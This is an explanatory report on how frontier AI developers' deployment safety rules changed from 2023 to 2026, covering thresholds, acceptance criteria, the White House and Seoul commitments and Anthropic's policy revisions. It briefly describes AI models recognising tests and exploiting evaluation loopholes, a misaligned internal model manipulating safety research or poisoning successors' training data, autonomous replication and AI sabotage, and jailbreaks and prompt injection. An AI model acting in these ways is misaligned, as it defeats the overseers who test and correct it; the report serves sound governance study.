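# How the test for "safe enough to deploy" has changed for frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

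## What it means to call a model safe enough to deploy

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Before releasing one, its developer has to judge whether it is safe enough for other people to use. Since September 2023, developers have published the rules they say they use to make that judgement. These documents, generally called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to these documents.

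The frameworks cover a few extreme dangers. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports growing agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and on AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or automate AI research.

Developers often revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted nine versions of Anthropic's, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. A revision can tidy the wording or replace the test itself. If it replaces the test, the same model may fail the old test and pass the new one.

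### The parts of a deployment rule

A deployment rule has a trigger, the finding that puts the rest of the rule into effect. In most frameworks the trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. Thresholds for misuse usually refer to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something harmful compared with not having the model. A typical threshold is reached when a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon.

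*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why developers measure a model's capability rather than its risk, though risk would seem the more natural thing to measure. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and both depend on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Estimates of risk are still very unreliable. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it suits a first filter for picking out models that need scrutiny. Capability is easier to test than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

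The rule also needs a standard of evidence, and frameworks with the same threshold can set very different ones. Under one standard, the developer may go ahead if tests show that the model is below the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the reasoning behind this an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A more cautious standard requires safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so the developer does not have to establish that the model is dangerous before adding them. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a November update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models that year because their tests could not exclude meaningful help with biological weapons.

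The most demanding standard requires the developer to show that a model is safe. Developers are usually expected to do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries have since adopted it. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the argument must concern outcomes and explain why the evidence gives enough assurance that the risk is acceptable. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case. Once a model is too capable for the developer to argue that it couldn't do great damage, the developer has to argue that control measures would hold, or that the model behaves well despite what it could do.

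It is uncertain how well safety cases transfer to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers designed them for mature technical systems, and that they are less useful where hazards are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case also cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. The simpler standards rely on test results, which can be misleading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. One remedy is a safety margin, a gap between the measured level and the limit that allows for such errors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers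 often leave it out.

Safeguards are the measures that reduce harm from a capable model: training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitoring its use, limiting access, and protecting the weights (the model's numerical parameters) from theft. Developers usually layer them so that one can catch what another misses. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk. A framework needs a stated test, called a risk acceptance criterion, for whether that risk is low enough to proceed. Many frameworks therefore contain two thresholds in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. Reaching the capability threshold triggers further assessment, and the acceptance criterion then determines whether the residual risk is acceptable.

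Frontier AI companies generally write their own safety criteria, run most of the tests and judge the results. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic failure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes lack a clear decision-maker, numerical thresholds and independent audits. Outsiders learn the outcome mostly from a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Since 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from all the models its policy covers.

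Finally, the rule has to define deployment. Public release can take two forms. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor users and withdraw access, whereas one that publishes the weights gives up control over how others modify the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore warns that a comparison made on the day of release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model could cause later. Deployment can also mean trusted access, in which only vetted users receive the model or its riskiest functions.

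Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. A model used in the company's own research may have access to training pipelines and weights that no customer could reach. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that such a model, if misaligned or compromised, could manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successors. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover these risks. The line between internal deployment and research is also hard to draw. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a system in daily operational use can pass for exempt "research".

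### Five decision rules and one example

The frameworks repeatedly use five kinds of acceptance criterion, often in combination. The same model can pass one and fail another, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. Multiplying attempts by success rate by cost per success gives $20 million a year in harm without any AI model. A new model, if released without safeguards, would raise the success rate to 3%, but the developer has safeguards that prevent 90% of that increase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplication with its own illustrative values.

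| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Annual harm | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | $20 million | none |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | $60 million | $40 million |
| Model with safeguards | 12 | $24 million | $4 million |

Under a **ceiling on capability**, the developer does not release a model above a stated level of ability, whatever safeguards it has. If the ceiling is a doubling of the attackers' success rate, this model fails, because without safeguards it triples the rate. The rule needs only one measurement and avoids most arguments about how well safeguards work, but it would also block a model whose safeguards stopped practically all misuse. The result still depends on the standard of evidence. Suppose the ceiling were a 2% success rate and tests put the model's rate somewhere between 1.5% and 3.5%. The developer could release the model if the rule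 blocked release only on proof of a breach, but not if the developer had to rule out a breach.

**A list of required safeguards.** Under this test, a developer may deploy a model above the threshold once it has installed the measures on the list, for instance refusal training, a classifier, account monitoring and secure storage of the weights. The model would pass even if those measures stopped only half of the increase in harm, leaving $20 million of added harm instead of $4 million. Whoever writes the list is predicting that the measures will be enough, and that prediction can be wrong. In tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, sophisticated attackers who used prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent safeguards) succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. However, an outsider can check whether the listed measures are in place far more easily than they can check an estimate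 of harm.

**An absolute limit on residual risk** caps the harm a model may add compared with a world without it, whatever competitors do. If the limit is $1 million a year, the guarded model fails because it adds $4 million. To pass, its safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of the harm the model would add without them. The developer could also offer the model only to vetted customers. If vetting kept out nine in ten attackers, the added harm would fall to $400,000.

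Older industries work this way. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, operators must typically reduce risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues value risk limits mainly because they are defined directly in terms of harm to society, while capability thresholds use a proxy for it. They add that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is tolerable. However, a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Because risk estimates are so poor,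 Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

A marginal-risk test measures the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. Suppose a developer wants to deploy a model with safeguards, but a rival has already released an equally capable model without any. Attackers already succeed 3% of the time and do $60 million of harm. The developer's model passes the test because it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, and it would still pass for the same reason if every safeguard were removed.

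In favor of this test, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) grant in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company may reasonably ask why it should spend time and money on measures that do not make the world appreciably safer. A developer bound to a fixed standard may also fall behind less careful competitors. But the test's result depends on three assumptions that Williams and colleagues consider questionable: that attackers know of the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. If the people behind half of the 1,000 attempts had never heard of the rival, the guarded model would add $2 million of harm, and an unguarded one would add $20 million.

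The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The guarded model adds $4 million in harm compared with the world before modern AI, but nothing compared with a world that already has the rival model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. A baseline that moves with each release also lets harm accumulate slowly. If the rule allows any model that adds less than $5 million to the harm already possible, ten successive releases that add $4 million each would all pass, and together they would add $40 million, as much as the single unguarded model in the example. For this reason, the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) said that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal comparisons.

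Under a **risk-benefit test**, the model passes if its benefits are worth more than the $4 million of harm it adds. A widely used product would pass easily, and the result depends almost entirely on who values the benefits and how. Customers and the developer get most of the benefit, while victims of the attacks bear the harm. If the benefits were valued at $50 million, the model would pass without any safeguards, so a sensible version of the rule has to compare the available options, not just check that benefits exceed harm. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical settings where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to measure, which describes most of what the frameworks cover.

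### Three explanations for the changes

In the example, a developer that switched from the residual limit to the marginal test could release a model it would otherwise have had to hold back, even though attackers would find it no harder to use. Three explanations for such a change are plausible, and more than one could be true of the same revision.

Developers and governments may have been converging on a shared definition of "safe enough". Evidence for this would be that frameworks that began far apart ended up with similar thresholds and standards of evidence and the same kind of acceptance criterion, so that a given model would get the same verdict under each. Persistent differences in verdict would count against convergence, even if the documents looked alike. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence, because two companies can both promise "acceptable" residual risk while one measures risk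 against a 2023 baseline and the other against its competitors' latest models.

Alternatively, the rules may have loosened toward what developers could already do. If so, companies would have dropped or softened requirements they were about to miss, without any new finding about the danger, and most revisions would have weakened the rules. Delayed releases, burdensome new requirements, and old requirements that a company kept despite struggling to meet them would be evidence against this explanation. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. This is substantial evidence that the written commitments became weaker overall. It is less strong as evidence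 of motive, because the count does not establish whether a company had good reason to drop a commitment, and it gives a lost reporting duty the same weight as a lost promise to halt. Zhu also relied on a language model for the coding and individually reviewed about a third of the rows.

Finally, the rules may have followed evidence about capabilities. If so, each change should come after a dated test result, incident or study that concerns the provision that changed and supports changing it in that direction. Evidence of greater danger should also have tightened the rules at least as readily as reassuring evidence loosened them. Loosening requirements while measured capabilities rose would need another justification, such as proof of better safeguards.

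Timing alone doesn't show whether a developer had good reason to loosen a rule. Loosening it just before a model would have breached it is suspicious, but that is also when the developer is testing hardest and learning most about the danger. The first frameworks addressed capabilities that did not yet exist, so some of their provisions were bound to be mistaken, and correcting an excessive one can look like retreat. Suppose a careful new study found that the invented model raises the attackers' success rate to 1.5%, not 3%. The unguarded model would then add $10 million of harm and the guarded one $1 million, and the developer could fairly relax a requirement it had based on the higher figure. If it instead raised its limit from $1 million to $5 million because its safeguards still stopped only nine-tenths of the increase, it would release the same model without having learned anything new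 about the danger.

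## Promises to governments: the White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises. The first was to have employees and outsiders test models for dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous control of other systems. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises were to research societal risks and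 to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises were meant to ensure that products were safe before release. The drafters evidently expected test results to matter, because the reporting promise covers the adversarial testing that companies use to decide whether deployment is appropriate. But none of the promises set a level of acceptable risk. A company that tested its model and found that it gave substantial help with a biological weapon had done the testing it promised, and could still decide whether to release the model.

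The July version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments also lacked enforcement. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press noted in a story published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

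Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It supported the request with a paper on possible practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six months later, at a second summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, developers formally promised to publish such policies.

### What the Seoul text requires

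Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul text begins by repeating all eight of those promises in the same order. The new material is in eight numbered clauses, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full.

Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They have to consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work.

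Under Clause II, each company must set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must check whether a model has breached them and monitor how close the model is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

Clause III adds that companies must explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk within the thresholds. Clause IV sets a condition that has no equivalent in the White House commitments. A company may develop or deploy a model further only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot achieve this.

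The other four clauses support the first four. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), to assign people and resources to the work (VI), to publish how they are carrying it out unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information (VII), and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" (VIII).

A footnote lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors. This makes clause IV harder to apply. Good safeguards can bring a model back below a threshold defined as an amount of expected harm. But a classifier that blocks dangerous requests does not reduce the underlying model's capabilities, so a company that uses a capability threshold also needs a risk acceptance criterion, which the Seoul text does not supply.

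It doesn't supply a number either. In the earlier cyberattack example, a signatory with a limit of $1 million a year would have to hold the guarded model back. One with a $5 million limit could release it, and so could one that compared it with a rival's unguarded model. All three could plausibly argue that they had complied, as long as they explained their choices. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the same month, identified this gap. It said that where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards suffice are crucial, but that it is hard to write commitments about either. It also described the absence of anything on internal deployment as regrettable.

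Governments had a minor part in setting the thresholds. Companies should define them "with input from trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered "as appropriate", and in line with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. The text gives no specific role to other countries where people use the model. It does not require government approval for a threshold or let any government veto a release, but Clause VII provides for companies to share details with governments that they cannot share publicly.

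Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to publicly explain the reasons for any changes. Zhu's comparison of successive versions showed that they have a poor record of doing so.

### Who published a framework by the Paris summit

Signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies had signed by then: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little to do, because they had frameworks before Seoul. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the commitments were inspired by those three frameworks.

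METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, gives the position about a month after the deadline.

| Position about a month after the Paris deadline | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
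| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, six months late. The six companies in the last row were still without a framework when METR updated the list that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number of defaulters at eight of twenty, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as having failed. All three Chinese signatories are among them, but so are companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

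Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether the original sixteen signatories had kept each part of it. Most, including Meta, which had published a framework, fell short on at least one part, according to the group's press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (EIN Presswire, 2025). This test is strict, since one missing element counts as failure, but some of the missing elements were central. METR found in December 2025 that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks contained neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment, although Nvidia's had conditions for halting development.

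### What the compliance studies found

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

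The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests for every kind of risk listed in the testing promise. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security practices secret, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing how. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies that make no such models passed automatically. Even a perfect score would not show that a company's models were safe enough to release, because the commitments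 never defined "safe enough". Wang and colleagues mainly criticise the lack of any mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it.

The closest equivalent for Seoul is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. A company that adopted every leading practice found in any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power and go well beyond what the companies promised at Seoul, so a low score is not a breach of those commitments. More directly relevant to compliance, the study found that many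 commitments in the frameworks are too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept them, even though the Seoul footnote had specified that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The latest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-minus. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no framework more than two years after signing. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, but at least for Anthropic, this is based on the company's own survey answers.

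The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Clause IV of the Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions. A company could try to reconcile such a condition with the clause by basing its threshold on marginal risk, so that a model as dangerous as its rivals' never reaches the threshold. The wording arguably permits this, but doing so would greatly weaken the promise not to deploy.

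The grades depend heavily on who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest overall score, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection may be fair for some grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

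### The thresholds governments never set

At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first such agreement. Shared thresholds would have defined the limits that the company commitments left unspecified.

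Later summits turned to other matters. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers think the Paris summit began a shift from governance to commerce. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies made two new voluntary commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither sets a limit on risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but the official outcome omitted both. The American delegation rejected centralised global oversight.

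The Seoul commitments still stand because no later summit replaced them, but companies continue to set their own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that companies had produced these thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and often relied on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. They proposed common minimum thresholds, which governments had undertaken to develop two years earlier.

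There is still a good case that Seoul gave today's frameworks their shared form. Most of them follow the sequence in Clauses I to IV: assessment, thresholds, safeguards and a condition for halting. Only three signatories had a framework before the summit, and twelve had at least a draft soon after the deadline. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Some of these companies might have written one anyway, particularly with European regulation on the way, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Because three frameworks predated the summit, Seoul's contribution was mainly to spread an existing format to other companies.

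The other reading is that the companies agreed to have a limit without agreeing what it was. A company left to set its own threshold may choose badly. It may also underestimate its model's risk, intentionally or not, to stay below that threshold, as experts warned in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most of them wanted companies to disclose any breach publicly, which Seoul's general transparency clauses do not explicitly require. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of voluntary commitments as "failing" because the laboratories define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the promises unilaterally. It acknowledges that several laboratories have delayed or restricted a deployment after their own evaluations.

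Both readings are correct because they concern different parts of the rule. The Seoul commitments led companies to converge on what a framework should contain, but gave them no reason to reach the same verdict on the same model. American law has so far kept this division, prescribing what a framework must cover and leaving developers to set the thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

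## Anthropic's first rule, 2023 to 2025: required safeguards and the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the Seoul summit called for rules of this kind. Under the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy concerned catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic revised the policy three times over the next twenty months. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the policy's stricter safeguards.

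### Safety levels, fixed tests and a pause

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered current models at the time, including Claude 2, whose information about weapons was too unreliable, or too easy to find elsewhere, to add much risk. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to define it and its tests before training an ASL-3 model.

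Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security for the weights, had to be in place before Anthropic trained or stored a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used it, inside or outside the company. At ASL-3, the deployment measures included automatic misuse detection, logs that went back at least 30 days, and red-teaming, which tested the safeguards by having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend "many dozens of hours" on each topic, and Anthropic could deploy the model only if they failed to get such help.

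Anthropic measured the risk of misuse against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' language models out of this baseline, which ruled out the marginal-risk test that some developers later adopted.

Anthropic promised to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is a measure that expresses all progress in training as if it came from more computing power. For example, if a company trains a better model on the same chips by improving its methods, and the old methods would have needed four times the computing power to match it, effective compute has grown fourfold.

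Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer by designing its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold. It would then still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

When deciding whether a model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to count any ability that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the model's original training cost. Someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove a model's refusals within that budget, so refusals did not help a model stay below ASL-3.

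For autonomy, Anthropic published five sample tasks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level by passing at least half the tasks. Anthropic published no equivalent for biological weapons because it was still working out what to test, so even in 2023 the policy's tests were only partly fixed in advance.

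If a model set off a warning before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could conclude that the test had been too sensitive and replace it, but it had to update the public policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training.

### Version 2.0: a heavier burden of proof and fewer fixed requirements

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic gave its reasons for the revision in a changelog, which it reprinted in version 2.2 of the policy (2025).

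| Change in version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety levels now describe safeguards, not models | Safeguards can target specific capabilities | Neither |
| An affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too sensitive, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one | Neither overall: stricter on proof, harder to check |
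| Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | At the level first chosen, it does not call for ASL-3 | Looser |
| A new threshold covers AI that advances AI research | Progress could outpace testing | Tighter |
| The three-month testing interval becomes six months | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough ones | Looser |
| The sixfold buffer and 1% budget go | The science cannot support a precise buffer, and specific methods become outdated | Looser |
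| Required outcomes replace lists of safeguards | Safeguards can adapt as knowledge improves | Looser |
| Security standards specify which attackers they cover | The threat models needed clarifying | Looser |
| Internal and vetted users need access controls and monitoring, not intensive red-teaming | Safeguards should fit the setting | Looser |
| Anthropic must write capability and safeguards reports and seek more outside input | Decision-makers get a fuller picture and better feedback | Tighter |

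The new burden of proof mattered most for Opus 4. In 2023 a model stayed at ASL-2 unless testing produced a warning sign. Under version 2.0 Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. It had to identify the likely threats, test versions of the model without refusal training, and forecast how much more capable later improvements might make it. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The new rule was stricter, but outsiders could no longer compare a score with a pass mark that Anthropic had published beforehand.

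The change to autonomous replication weakened the rule. A model that passed half the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards under the 2023 text, but under version 2.0 the same result led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap while it worked to understand the threats better. The correction may well be reasonable, but the changelog cites no study or test result to support it.

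Anthropic had also recently fallen short of several requirements that it relaxed. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls that it disclosed in October 2024:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which the ambiguous text could have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step.
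- In one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. This partly fits the explanation that rules loosened toward what developers could already do, though a three-day delay is trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Its reasons for dropping the buffer have some merit, because a precise number that nobody can measure gives false reassurance. But Anthropic had learned about the limits of its tests, not that its models were less dangerous than it had thought, and it could have responded to the same uncertainty by setting its warnings to trigger earlier.

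The move from lists to outcomes removed several requirements that outsiders could have checked. Expert red-teaming no longer had an expected number of hours, and the 30-day minimum for logs became "any necessary retention". Anthropic also explicitly declined to set pass-fail criteria for red-teaming. The 2023 rule's red-teaming requirement already contained an outcome standard, which can be more demanding than a list, so version 2.0 mostly removed detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a later rewrite, still describes specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

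Anthropic described the new security scope as a clarification, but the change also lowered the standard. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised that states would not be able to steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense". The revised version excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models from distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs), saying those models were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

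By version 2.2, the rule on cyberattacks had also become looser, a change that does not appear in the changelog. The 2023 text required red-teaming of ASL-3 models for cybersecurity risks as well as weapons. In version 2.2, Anthropic set no separate threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them, because it considered the right threshold and safeguards unclear.

The policies also differ in how they treat competitors. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. By version 2.2, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. This added an exception based on marginal risk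 to a rule with a fixed baseline, because Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

### Two revisions before the release

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. It tightened the rule by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also loosened the rule by dropping the promise to define the next level's tests by the time Anthropic developed a model at the current level. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

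Less than two months later, the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 would have required Anthropic to keep its old promise. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both were partly right, because the policy contained the thresholds but neither the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised in 2023 nor a full account of the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic did run ASL-4 tests on Opus 4 and publish results. The policy's changelog recorded that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but the summary on its website mentioned only the new commitment to review thresholds. That omission fits the pattern Zhu found across companies.

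Version 2.2, effective 14 May, changed which employees ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as anyone who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 still covered other employees. The policy did not specify which systems counted or how many people could get access to them.

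Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later, on 22 May. *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) welcomed the protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". Anthropic's explanation, repeated in its later changelog, is that the weapons threat it worried about most involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would therefore make little difference to the risk. For the threshold on AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally did not depend on theft.

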